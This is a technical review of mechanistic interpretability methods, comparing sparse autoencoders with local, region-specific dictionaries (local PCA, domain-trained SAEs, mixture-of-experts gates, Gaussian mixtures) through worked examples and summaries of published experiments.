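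The best division minimizes the sum of the leftover variance and a penalty for rank. This resembles k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning each point to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points. This method also fits a local PCA in each cluster, with a rank that can differ between clusters.

Budd and colleagues describe the model as sensitive to local intrinsic dimension because of this variable rank. This is true for flat pieces, but the rank can exceed the dimension of a curved one. For example, a region that contains a whole circle of radius 1 has variance 0.5 along each of two axes, so with a small λ the model would give it rank 2, although a circle has dimension 1.

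An SAE gives up some of this accuracy because its regions have to reuse atoms. In return, each atom keeps the same direction wherever it is active, so a reader who learns what it stands for can, at least in principle, use that knowledge in every region. In the local PCA model, a weight of 3 on the second axis of one region is unrelated to a weight of 3 on the second axis of another. Even within a region, rotating the axes changes no output, so only the plane they span is meaningful.

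The theorem guarantees an advantage over an SAE only if the local model can use the SAE's own regions, each with a separate centroid and axes. Nobody could fit separate parameters for every set of active atoms that occurs in a large SAE, so the theorem does not show that a practical local model will reconstruct activations better. Its loss penalizes rank but not the number of regions, so a model with one region per data point would have no error and no penalty. A local model with 1,000 regions has a less constrained map in each region than an SAE but far fewer regions, and the theorem does not establish which difference matters more. Budd and colleagues acknowledge that they set aside the question of the best model with shared atoms.

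The paper reports a small experiment on 100 points in the plane, drawn from a line, a square and a diagonal. A TopK autoencoder with 80 atoms had a lower error than k-means with three centres, but a higher error than k-means with one PCA axis per cluster. The paper presents this order as agreeing with the theory, but the theory does not predict it. By a rough calculation, 80 atoms spaced evenly around a circle, with one active at a time, would leave a mean squared error below 0.001. K-means with PCA would leave about 0.016 from the square alone, if the points fill it evenly. So the autoencoder probably had the higher error because of how it was trained.

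### Choosing one piece or adding several

A local model assigns each activation to one piece. Fractional responsibilities don't change this, since they measure uncertainty about which piece is right. But text usually has several properties at once. A token can occur in a formal sentence about cold weather on Monday, and a language model might represent the style, the weather and the day separately and add them.

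Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this an additive mixture of manifolds. There are many manifolds M_1, M_2 and so on, each of low dimension. An activation is

x = Σ m_i, summed over the manifolds i in S

where S is a small set of active manifolds and m_i is one point on M_i. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, this is the familiar picture of one direction per concept. The definition extends that picture to concepts with a shape, such as a circle for the days of the week.

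The paper presents this as a working assumption. It does show that curved shapes exist in Llama-3.1-8B, using templates such as "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside" in which one value varies. Moving an activation along the resulting curve also changes the model's predictions smoothly. But varying one property at a time cannot show that several properties add up, so the evidence for curved pieces is much better than the evidence for sums.

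If embeddings are sums of features, a local model has difficulty representing each feature separately. For example, if the day lies on a circle and the temperature on a line segment perpendicular to the circle's plane, their sum is a piece of a cylinder. A local model can cover the cylinder with patches and reconstruct it well, but each patch represents a combination, such as "Monday and about 30 degrees", and no patch represents Monday alone.

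Bhalla and colleagues prove a version of this for models that reconstruct activations by averaging fixed points. If the points lie within ε of the combined shape, each is at least δ − ε away from the day circle, where δ is the length of the shortest temperature vector. A local model has axes as well as centroids, so it could represent the day along one axis and the temperature along another, but it would have to learn those axes separately in every patch.

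Shared atoms avoid this in principle. Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of atoms reconstructs every point on it to within a chosen error. Their subspace-capture theorem gives conditions for this. Let the manifold lie in an r-dimensional flat subspace, and let all atoms have length 1. Suppose that:

- some group of r atoms spans the subspace;
- no two atoms in the whole dictionary have a cosine similarity, positive or negative, as large as 1/(2r − 1);
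- the SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most λ.

Then those r atoms alone reconstruct the manifold with an error of at most a constant times λ. For r = 3, the limit on cosine similarity is 1/5, so every pair of atoms must be more than 78 degrees apart. When atoms are this close to perpendicular, those outside the group are poor substitutes for those inside it, so a sparse code has to use the group.

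The theorem describes a best case, because it assumes that training has already found the r atoms, and its proof replaces the trained encoder with a search that adds atoms one at a time and refits the weights. In real SAEs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that reconstructing a known shape took many more atoms than its dimension, so the capture was not compact. Different atoms covered different stretches of the shape. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account by the same team, one atom on the temperature curve is labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and an atom at the other end responds to extreme heat.

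Such an SAE has partly become a local model, but it has no record of which atoms belong together. The paper uses "shattering" for the extreme version, in which each stretch has its own atoms, and "dilution" for the messier mixture that was actually observed.

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) compared choice and sum on artificial data. They placed lines, circles, spheres and other shapes in random directions and made each data point by adding a few of them. Each model had to recover each shape's contribution. The mixture in the table is the kind Shafran and colleagues use, a set of Gaussian regions that each vary along a few axes.

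| Model | What it may combine | Share of each shape's variance recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian mixture | a weighted average of regions | 0.38 |
| TopK autoencoder | any s atoms | 0.53 |
| Gaussian mixture with the regions' subspaces added | several subspaces | 0.88 |
| Block-sparse featurizers, three versions | any few blocks of atoms | 0.93–0.97 |

The mixture's weights add up to one, so it can average (1, 0) and (0, 1) to get (0.5, 0.5), but it can't add them to get (1, 1). Summing the same subspaces instead of averaging them raised its score from 0.38 to 0.88, which suggests that it had found most of the shapes but was combining them wrongly. But the data were constructed as sums, so the result only shows what a local model loses if activations are sums.

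The block-sparse featurizer is a compromise between the two approaches. It divides a shared dictionary into blocks of a few atoms each, and each block switches on or off as a whole. Several blocks can be active at once, and the weights inside an active block are unconstrained. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes a whole colour circle that "can switch on as one atom". The featurizer would be a local model if only one block could be active and each block had a centroid, and it would be an SAE if every block contained one atom.

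### Counting atoms in two simple cases

The number of atoms each approach needs depends on the structure of the data. Suppose each text has one of 10 topics and, independently, one of 10 tones, and each activation is a topic vector plus a tone vector. A shared dictionary then needs 20 atoms, 10 for topics and 10 for tones, with two active at a time.

A local model with one region per topic needs 10 centroids, plus 10 tone atoms in each region, for a total of 110 vectors. The ten copies of "angry" are the same vector, but the model doesn't record this, so someone reading the dictionary has to recognise it ten times. If the topics are equally common, each copy is also trained on only a tenth of the angry text. The duplication grows with the number of regions. With 1,000 topics, a shared dictionary would need 1,010 atoms, while a local model would need 11,000 vectors. Mudide and colleagues found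 signs of such duplication in autoencoders divided into experts.

The local model has one small advantage here, because it permits exactly the 100 combinations that occur. The shared dictionary permits 190 pairs, including 90 that combine two topics or two tones.

Suppose there are 50 regions, each lying on its own 3-dimensional plane, and the planes are unrelated except that they all pass through a common point. A shared dictionary needs three atoms per plane, or about 150. The local model also needs 150 atoms, plus 50 centroids. So local dictionaries save no atoms, even in the case that suits them best.

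(Many SAEs allow only positive weights, which raises the shared count somewhat. Three atoms with positive weights cover only a wedge of the plane, so at least four are necessary, or 200 in total. Planes that do not pass through a common point would also need about 200, because each needs an atom for its position.)

The local model's advantage in this case is that it specifies which atoms go together. There are 551,300 ways to choose 3 atoms from 150, and only 50 of them take all three from the same plane. The shared dictionary can also combine two atoms from plane 7 with one from plane 31. If the planes are perpendicular and there is no noise, that would only increase the error. In a crowded space with noise, a mixed code may well fit a particular activation slightly better than the correct one, and the reader cannot tell the two apart.

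The count of 150 also assumes that all three atoms of a plane can be active together. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove what happens if they can't. Let a concept occupy d dimensions, and let its activations, all of length t, include at least a small patch of directions there. To reconstruct them all to within ε using at most s < d atoms at a time, a dictionary needs at least

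C (t/ε)^((d − s)/s)

atoms, where C does not depend on ε. With d = 3 and s = 1, the exponent is 2, so halving the allowed error quadruples the bound. With s = 2, the exponent is 1/2, and halving the error raises the bound by about 41%. Once s reaches 3, three atoms are enough and the error is zero. Since SAEs for language models typically have dozens of active atoms, this bound matters only when many concepts compete for them.

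Training may not produce a small dictionary even if one would be enough. Dalili and Mahdavi show this for the older SAEs that penalize the sum of the weights. For example, if the loss is half the squared error plus the sum of the weights, the best weights for representing the activation (3, 3) with the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 2 and 2. The penalty shrinks each weight from 3 to 2, and the loss is 1 + 4 = 5. Adding a diagonal atom, (0.71, 0.71), allows a single weight of 3.24 and lowers the loss to 3.74.

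The extra atom lowers the penalty even though the two original atoms could already reach every point in the plane. This proof does not cover TopK.

### The argument for local dictionaries

The argument for local dictionaries depends on activations gathering in regions and varying in only a few directions within each. If they do, the theorem in *SplInterp* identifies the best centroid and axes for each region. But this structure alone doesn't favour local dictionaries, because the example of the 50 planes had it and a shared dictionary still needed no more atoms than local ones.

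The argument for regional dictionaries also assumes that the directions differ from region to region, which is its weakest premise. Many properties of language appear in all kinds of text, such as singular and plural, past and present tense, capital letters, and tone. If a model represents the past tense with the same direction in legal and medical text, separate dictionaries will duplicate it, as in the case of topics and tones. But if the past tense shifts activations differently in the two kinds of text, one shared atom will fit neither very well, and separate atoms are worth adding.

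The argument also depends on each activation belonging mainly to one region. When an activation combines several equally important concepts, any choice of region is somewhat arbitrary, and the local dictionary has to account for everything that the choice left out. The gate must also find the right region. If it picks the wrong one, the activation gets the wrong centroid and all the correct atoms become unavailable, whereas an SAE that misses one atom can still use the others.

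Finally, restricting the combinations has to bring some benefit, most likely a simpler description that gives one region and a position within it instead of a list of several dozen atoms. Fel and colleagues have evidence that grouping atoms into blocks can shorten descriptions. Using activations from DINOv3, a vision model, they counted the bits needed to name the active blocks, record their weights and correct the remaining error. Blocks of two to four dimensions needed fewer bits than single atoms. The differences between block sizes were small, so they treat only the direction of this effect as reliable.

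That result concerns images and blocks that can be active together, so it supports grouping more than separate regions. A group also may not represent a single concept. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026), another study of vision models, shows learned groups that respond to unrelated parts of images.

Defenders of local dictionaries have a good reply to the objection about recurring features, which is to add shared atoms to the local ones:

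x ≈ μ_k + D_kγ + D_0δ

Here D_0 is a dictionary that every region can use, and δ is the list of its weights. In the example of topics and tones, the 10 centroids would remain and D_0 would hold the 10 tones, so the total would fall from 110 to 20, the same as for a fully shared dictionary.

Other designs also combine sharing with grouping. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) builds each composite feature from a fixed selection of atoms in a common base dictionary, so one atom can belong to several groups. However, these features describe products of pairs of activation entries and do not divide activations into regions.

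In the combined model, the split between D_k and D_0 may be ambiguous. If both contain the direction (1, 0, 0), a total weight of 5 on it can be split as 5 and 0 or as 2 and 3, with the same reconstruction. The modeller needs an extra rule, such as a smaller penalty on shared atoms, and that rule will affect which features look local. The model is purely local if D_0 is empty, and the regional dictionaries are unnecessary if D_0 is large enough.

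How much to share depends on how much the axes of different regions overlap, which one can measure after training a purely local model. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a unit vector from the span of ten axes has, on average, only about 0.24% of its squared length within the span of ten unrelated axes. Overlaps far above this would show that the model has learned some of the same directions in different regions and that shared atoms could replace the copies.

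## Dictionaries trained on one chosen domain of text

The simplest way to get a local dictionary is to choose the region by hand, by collecting text on one subject, such as medicine, and training an SAE only on the activations from that text. Since there is no gate to learn, comparing this SAE with an otherwise similar general SAE can show whether restricting the data helps.

### Medicine and physics

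O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that interpretability research should move from general SAEs to domain-specific ones. They trained SAEs on layer 20 of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. For the larger model, the dictionaries ranged from 16,384 to about a million atoms, with a target L0 between 20 and about 650. At every L0, the medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance than the ready-made Gemma Scope SAEs and recovered more of the loss.

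Many of the new atoms are plainly medical, such as those for taste sensations, infectious mononucleosis, femur fractures and the hair cells of the inner ear. The Gemma Scope atoms that the paper lists for comparison include ones for "often", "get" and the articles "a" and "an". The contrast is imperfect, since the medical dictionary also has atoms for negation and for words like "except", and one that responds to "lapse" inside "prolapse".

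The size of the gain is hard to interpret because Gemma Scope's SAEs differ from the medical ones in how they were trained as well as in their data. About 94% of the medical examples also come from one collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and O'Neill and colleagues put every example into a uniform layout. An SAE trained on this text can learn the layout of an exam question along with the medicine, and both would raise its score. O'Neill and colleagues did not test the medical SAEs on other kinds of text.

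Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used a better baseline in an earlier study, *Decoding Dark Matter*. They started from a general SAE with 16,384 atoms at layer 12 of Gemma-2b. Using 9,200 tokens of physics papers as a seed, they searched a large web collection for similar passages and fine-tuned the SAE on the 13.9 million tokens they retrieved. For the baseline, they fine-tuned the same SAE on the whole web collection, so both versions had the same width and starting point.

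With the physics version spliced in, the language model had lower perplexity on physics text at L0 values from 60 to 140. The paper's main results do not include variance explained. The physics version's atoms also promoted a larger share of the rare words in physics papers, but they scored no better than the baseline's on automated interpretability.

Muhamed and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They then switched off the SAE atoms most responsible for this. Accuracy on the group it classified worst was 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with SAEs fine-tuned on similar biographies. After they retrained the classifier, accuracy was 89.0% and 89.5%, so the fine-tuned SAEs lost most of their advantage.

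### A comparison with only the data changed

The cleanest comparison is in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024). They trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, using conversations with chatbots for one and the Pile, a large general collection of text, for the other. Each SAE had 32,768 atoms and 400 million training tokens, with identical settings. They then scored both SAEs on both kinds of text.

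| Training text | Test text | L0 | Variance explained | Loss recovered | Increase in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% | 0.390 |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% | 0.502 |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% | 0.616 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% | 0.280 |

On chat text, the chat SAE left 23% less variance unexplained than the Pile SAE and used fewer atoms per token. On Pile text, it damaged the model's predictions more than twice as much as the Pile SAE did. Each SAE was trained only once and scored on 20 passages of each kind of text, but the differences are large and consistent.

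The chat SAE also had an atom that was active mainly at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest atom in the Pile SAE seemed to respond to harmful subject matter in general.

Each SAE explained about 81% of the variance on its own kind of text, so this experiment is better evidence that matching the training text to the test text helps than that training on a narrow domain does. Chats cover almost every subject, which makes them more a different mixture of text than a narrow subset.

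### Where the atoms go

The usual explanation for these gains is that a dictionary has a fixed number of atoms and training assigns them to frequent features first. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found atoms for only about 60% of London's boroughs in an SAE with 34 million atoms, although the language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, could list every borough. They then checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own atoms in three SAEs of different sizes. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own atom when its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of atoms that are ever active.

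By this rule, a medical term that occurs once in 10 million tokens needs a dictionary of roughly 10 million live atoms. If 1% of the text is medical and the term occurs only there, it occurs once in 100,000 medical tokens, so a dictionary trained on that text should need only about 100,000 live atoms. This is an extrapolation, because Templeton and colleagues measured only SAEs trained on general text. They could not tell whether the dictionary size needed depends on the term's frequency in the SAE's training text or in the language model's. The experiment with chat text and the Pile suggests that the SAE's training text matters a lot, since both SAEs described the same language model.

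Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn this explanation into a formal model. Feature i is present in a share p_i of activations and gets n_i of the N atoms. L_i(n_i) is the average loss on that feature when it is present. The best dictionary minimizes

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …, with n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + … = N

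If every feature is a single direction that is either on or off, one atom removes most of the loss from that feature, and a second atom doesn't reduce it further. The best dictionary with N atoms then has one atom for each of the N most frequent features.

For example, suppose a dictionary has three atoms to cover four features. In general text, commas are present in 30% of activations, the past tense in 20%, football in 2% and fever in 1%, so a general dictionary covers commas, the past tense and football. In medical text, fever rises to 10% and football falls to zero, so a medical dictionary covers fever instead of football. If each missed feature adds 1 to the loss, the general dictionary has an average loss of 0.10 per activation on medical text, and the medical dictionary has none. On general text, the average loss is 0.01 for the general dictionary and 0.02 for the medical one. Both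 dictionaries use two of their three atoms for commas and the past tense, and local dictionaries risk this duplication in every region.

The model assumes that each atom serves only one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues admit that both simplifications are false in practice. The model still fits a result from O'Neill and colleagues, who tried to predict each SAE's error from the original activation with a linear map. The errors of Gemma Scope's SAEs were easier to predict than those of the medical SAEs, as one would expect if the general dictionaries had too few atoms to cover medical directions.

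However, the freed atoms may not go to rare concepts. If a feature is curved, its loss can keep falling as more atoms divide the curve into shorter stretches. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single very common curved feature took up most of a dictionary of 100 million atoms, and only 3 million features got any atoms. It is not known whether this happens in real SAEs. In their experiments on artificial shapes, the effect went away when the points also varied in distance from the origin. Narrowing the data would not prevent the problem, since a curved feature that is common in medical text would also take up atoms in a medical dictionary.

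If frequency is what matters, researchers can change it without giving up general text. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), an SAE with 34 million atoms had few features on one safety-relevant topic. When researchers added synthetic text on that topic to the general training mix, the features became more specific. The note gives examples but no reconstruction scores.

Muhamed and colleagues changed the loss instead. They replaced the average over a batch with

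(1/t) log(average of exp(t × loss))

which approaches the largest loss in the batch as t grows. For losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2, while this formula gives 4.86 at t = 10. One badly reconstructed token therefore counts for much more. In the physics experiment, this version covered more of the rare words than ordinary fine-tuning did, and its atoms were easier to interpret.

### Losses outside the domain

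Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured what an SAE loses when it is specialized to a domain. They began with a general SAE at layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B, trained on educational web pages with 50 active atoms per token. It explained 0.719 of the variance on general text. They adapted it to each of three domains using a billion tokens, in one case by fine-tuning the whole SAE and in another by leaving it unchanged and adding 1,024 atoms. The table gives the fraction of variance explained.

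| Domain | General SAE, on the domain | Fine-tuned SAE, on the domain | Added atoms, on the domain | Fine-tuned SAE, on general text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.837 | 0.716 | 0.448 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.829 | 0.725 | 0.517 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.850 | 0.774 | 0.515 |

Fine-tuning gave the best scores within each domain, but on general text the fine-tuned SAEs explained far less variance, even though they used between 66 and 95 atoms per token.

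The added atoms avoid almost all of this loss. Koriagin and colleagues ran the general SAE on domain text and trained a small second SAE to predict the general SAE's error, x − x̂, from x. The final reconstruction, which is the sum of the two outputs, still explains about 0.72 of the variance on general text. However, training the small SAE on fewer than 100 million tokens could lower the score on general text by up to 31%.

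This is close to the combined design from the previous section, with a shared dictionary D_0 and a small local one, but without a gate. The added atoms are available to every activation but mostly stay inactive outside their domain because their scores there are too low. Adding the atoms for all three domains at once raised L0 on general text only from 50 to 52 and lowered the variance explained in each domain by at most about 0.01.

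A dictionary can reconstruct a domain better without learning new features. Drori (2024), in *Domain-specific SAEs*, compared three methods on school and college textbooks, using layer 12 of Gemma 2B: fine-tuning a general SAE, training a small SAE from scratch, and training a small SAE on the general one's errors. The first two preserved the language model's predictions slightly better than the third. But fine-tuning hardly moved the atoms, and the same passages activated them most, so a reader would have given them the same labels as before.

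The SAE trained on errors had rarer atoms that were less like the old ones. In a blind comparison, two raters judged its atoms more specific to the subject than those of the SAE trained from scratch. Koriagin and colleagues saw something similar in chemistry, where the atoms in the general SAE most similar to an added atom about hydrogen included one for personal relationships.

### Whether a domain is a region

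We should expect these gains whether or not medical activations form their own region of the space, so the gains do not show that strata exist. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, every activation is a sum of features from one common list, and medical text differs from other text only in how often each feature occurs. Narrowing the training data to medical text still helps in that model.

The added atoms are some evidence that separate regions are unnecessary, because they achieve much of the improvement within a dictionary that every activation shares. Full fine-tuning explained between 0.08 and 0.12 more of the variance within each domain, which could support local dictionaries, but it devotes an entire dictionary to one domain. Covering general text and all three domains this way takes four full dictionaries, compared with one dictionary and 3,072 extra atoms. Koriagin and colleagues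 did not train a single SAE as wide as the four together, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning does better because the dictionaries are separate or because they have more atoms in total.

*A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (Luthra, 2026) compared four SAEs of 256 atoms each, assigned by topic label, with a single SAE of 1,024 atoms. The four SAEs had a slightly higher error (0.0031 against 0.0026), but this is weak evidence because each had only about 50 training samples, or roughly one for every five atoms.

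None of these studies measured whether a domain's activations lie apart from the rest or vary in a different number of directions. Topic labels also apply to whole documents, while each activation belongs to a single token. A comma in a medical report may have nearly the same activation as a comma in a novel, in which case the topic label separates two points that belong together. Or the two activations may carry so much context that they are far apart. Unlike a topic label, a learned gate can adapt to either case, because it assigns each token according to its activation.

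## Rules for assigning an activation to a region

A learned gate computes a score for every region and either assigns the activation to the region with the highest score or gives that region the most weight. Most gates turn scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. For example, scores of 1 and 0 become weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it does not move the boundaries between regions, as Su, Gong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth*.

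| Gate | Score | Shape of the regions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest centroid | −‖x − μ_k‖² | convex cells with flat walls |
| Attention gate (Li and Sarwate) | (W_q z)·k_e / √Q | convex cones from the origin |
| Affine gate of the Switch SAE (Mudide and colleagues) | w_e·(x − b) | convex cones from the point b |
| Gaussian mixture (Shafran and colleagues) | log of π_k N(x; μ_k, C_k) | curved walls, sometimes several pieces |

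(A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.)

### Flat walls

As with the regions of a TopK autoencoder, the term ‖x‖² in the squared distance is the same for every region and drops out. The nearest centroid is therefore the one with the largest value of μ_k·x − ‖μ_k‖²/2. Regions j and k tie where

(μ_j − μ_k)·x = (‖μ_j‖² − ‖μ_k‖²)/2

If each activation is assigned to the region with the nearest centroid, the boundary between two neighboring regions is flat, halfway between their centroids and at right angles to the line joining them. For centroids at (0, 0) and (3, 0), the boundary is the line x = 1.5. The resulting regions are called Voronoi cells.

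Any gate whose scores have the form w_k·x + c_k also has flat walls. Su and colleagues note that its regions form a power diagram, which Budd and colleagues also found inside TopK autoencoders. Changing a constant c_k shifts the walls of region k without tilting them. Setting every c_k to −‖w_k‖²/2 gives a nearest-centroid gate with the rows w_k as centroids, and *TWIN-MoE* (2026) calculates a router's constants this way to get Voronoi cells.

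### Cones

Li and Sarwate's gate multiplies the last-layer vector z by a matrix W_q to get a shorter vector with Q entries, the query. It then compares the query with one learned key k_e for each expert:

weights = softmax(W_q z · k_e / √Q)

Dividing by √Q stops the scores from growing with the length of the query. The design comes from attention, but each expert's score is just the linear function v_e·z, where v_e = W_qᵀk_e/√Q, with no constant added.

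If the scores have no constant term, multiplying z by a positive number scales every score by the same factor, so the top choice depends only on the direction of z. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson give a short proof that each expert's region in such a router is a convex cone with its tip at the origin. Expert i has the highest score wherever (v_i − v_j)·z > 0 for every other expert j. Any positive multiple of a solution also satisfies these inequalities, as does any point between two solutions.

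The length of z still affects the weights. If the scores are 1 and 0, doubling z raises the top weight from 0.73 to 0.88, and multiplying z by ten raises it to 0.99995. *L2R* (2026) criticises dot-product routers for this sensitivity to scale.

Cones cannot separate clusters that lie in the same direction from the origin, such as those centred at (2, 0) and (10, 0). They also put z and −z in different regions. If expert i scores higher than expert j at z, then (v_i − v_j)·z is positive, so it is negative at −z and j scores higher there. This is awkward for a model whose dictionaries have no centroids, because such a dictionary can in principle describe z and −z equally well by flipping the signs of its weights.

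The gate also uses only six directions in z to assign it, however many entries z has. Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, and seven experts have six independent differences.

The Switch SAE's gate subtracts a learned point first:

weights = softmax(W(x − b))

W has one row w_e per expert, and b has as many entries as the activation. The argument about cones now applies to x − b, so the cones' shared tip moves from the origin to b. Mudide and colleagues initialize b at the geometric median of a batch, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the batch's activations. At the start of training, the cones therefore meet in the middle of the activations, and the gate sorts activations by their direction from b but not their distance. A tight cluster around b would be split among several experts.

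This limits the gate less when there are many dimensions. A Switch gate that uses the centroids as the rows of W reproduces nearest-centroid assignment exactly if b is equally far from all of them. Three centroids in a plane have such a point unless they lie on one line. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, up to 769 centroids have one, barring similar special arrangements, which is well above the 2 to 128 experts that Mudide and colleagues use. Li and Sarwate's gate has its tip fixed at the origin, so using the centroids as weights reproduces nearest-centroid assignment only if they all have the same length.

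### Curved walls

A Gaussian mixture needs no separate gate, because Bayes' rule gives the responsibility of each region:

R_k(x) = π_k N(x; μ_k, C_k) / [sum of π_j N(x; μ_j, C_j) over all regions j]

Here π_k is the region's share of the data and N is the Gaussian density. The covariance C_k records how far the region spreads in each direction. Shafran and colleagues build it as W_kW_kᵀ + Ψ, where the columns of W_k are the region's loadings and Ψ is noise that all regions share. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the numerator is

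log π_k − ½ log det C_k − ½ (x − μ_k)ᵀ C_k⁻¹ (x − μ_k)

A region scores well for an activation x if it holds a large share of the data, is compact (its covariance has a small determinant), and has its centre within a few of the region's standard deviations of x. When all regions have the same covariance C, the term xᵀC⁻¹x is the same for each and cancels, so the boundaries between regions are flat. When the covariances differ, the quadratic terms don't cancel, and the boundaries are quadratic surfaces such as ellipsoids and hyperboloids.

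Suppose region A is centred at (0, 0), with standard deviations of 3 horizontally and 0.1 vertically. Region B is centred at (3, 0), with standard deviations of 0.5 in both directions, and the two have equal weights. The point (2, 0) is nearer to B's centre, so a nearest-centroid gate gives it to B. But it is only two thirds of a standard deviation from A's centre and two standard deviations from B's. The densities are

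- A: 1/(2π × 3 × 0.1) × e^(−(2/3)²/2) = 0.531 × 0.801 = 0.425
- B: 1/(2π × 0.5 × 0.5) × e^(−2²/2) = 0.637 × 0.135 = 0.086

A's responsibility is 0.425/(0.425 + 0.086), or about 0.83. At (2, 0.3), three standard deviations above A's long axis, it falls to 0.06.

The boundary under Bayes' rule is a hyperbola. Along the horizontal axis, the rule assigns points to B only between about x = 2.49 and x = 3.68 and to A on both sides, so A's region consists of two separate pieces. The flat boundary at x = 1.5 would assign 31% of A's points to B, while Bayes' rule misassigns about 12% of them.

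Quadratic boundaries can also separate strata that cross. For example, a horizontal and a vertical line that meet at the origin can be modelled by two Gaussians, the first with standard deviations of 3 along x and 0.1 along y, and the second with these values swapped. Both Gaussians have the same centre, so distances to the centroids can't distinguish them. With equal weights, the horizontal Gaussian has the higher posterior probability wherever |x| > |y|, a bow-tie-shaped region that contains the whole horizontal line except the origin.

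An affine gate separates two experts with a single flat boundary, so it cannot put two crossing lines on opposite sides. Four experts could take one arm each, but someone would then have to work out that opposite arms belong to the same line. A gate that picks several experts at once is more flexible. Su and colleagues show that the total region of each expert is then a union of convex pieces and generally not convex.

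### Hard and soft assignment

Hard assignment describes an activation using only the selected region's dictionary, while soft assignment combines contributions from all regions in proportion to their weights. Nearest-centroid gates and the Switch SAE use hard assignment. Li and Sarwate use soft weights, as do Shafran and colleagues.

Soft and hard assignment may differ little for Gaussians in many dimensions. Suppose an activation's squared distance, measured in standard deviations, is greater from region B than from region A by 0.01 per coordinate. Over 4,096 coordinates the gap is 41, which multiplies the odds in favour of A by e^20.5, or nearly 800 million. Most responsibilities in such a space are probably close to 0 or 1.

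Hard assignment makes the output jump at every boundary between regions. In *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) study these jumps in the expert layers of language and vision models. They prove that nearly all the space close to a jump is close to a tie between just two experts.

Such near-ties could be common. In a plane, about 1.3% of a disc's area lies within a hundredth of its radius of a given line through the centre. In 768 dimensions, about 22% of a ball's volume lies that close to a given hyperplane through the centre. Real activations do not fill a ball evenly, so this is only a rough guide, but two almost identical activations may often be described with unrelated atoms. Tran Huu and colleagues blend experts only near the boundaries between regions, which removes the jumps with little extra computation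 and also improved performance in their tests.

Full soft assignment also removes the jumps, but it makes what each dictionary describes less distinct. In a small controlled model, *Mixture-of-Experts as Soft Clustering* (2026) found that experts behind a fully soft gate received more varied inputs, with variance spread over more directions, than experts behind a hard gate. If local dictionaries behave the same way, a soft gate could make a region look higher-dimensional than it is.

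Li and Sarwate's model also combines its experts' outputs in a weighted sum, so the experts may learn to offset each other's errors instead of specialising, a problem Jacobs and colleagues warned about.

### Training through a hard choice

Neural networks learn by following the slope of the error. A hard choice of region provides no useful slope for training the gate, because a tiny change to the gate usually leaves the chosen region, and therefore the error, unchanged.

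Mudide and colleagues get around this by multiplying the chosen expert's output by its softmax weight p:

x̂ = p E(x − b_pre) + b_pre

If the expert reproduces x − b_pre exactly, the squared error is (1 − p)²‖x − b_pre‖². This error falls as p rises, so training raises p when the gate has chosen a good expert. While p is below 1, however, the expert must output more than the correct displacement to reconstruct x exactly. At p = 0.8, it must output 1.25 times that displacement.

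The gate is trained without any measure of how well the experts it didn't select would have done. Shazeer and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that a gate must therefore use at least two experts at a time. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) found in *Switch Transformers* that one expert is enough, and the Switch SAE takes its design from that work.

The straight-through estimator is another solution. It applies the hard choice when computing the output but ignores it when computing the slope. Li and Sarwate use it inside their dictionaries, where each expert keeps only the s largest entries of its code. If the code is (0.9, 0.5, 0.4) and s is 1, the dictionary uses (0.9, 0, 0). The true slope is zero for the two discarded entries, but the estimator passes a signal to all three, so a discarded entry can grow until the dictionary keeps it. However, the estimator's slope belongs to a different function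 from the one the model computes. Li and Sarwate's gate is soft and does not need the estimator, but a hard gate could use it, with weights of 1 and 0 for the output and 0.6 and 0.4 for the slope.

Gaussian mixtures avoid the problem because their densities vary smoothly with the centroids and loadings. Shafran and colleagues adjust these parameters to make the training activations more probable. The parameters that describe a region therefore also determine which activations belong to it. The other two models have gates with separate parameters, so a gate can define a region that its dictionary fits poorly.

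### Collapse and load balancing

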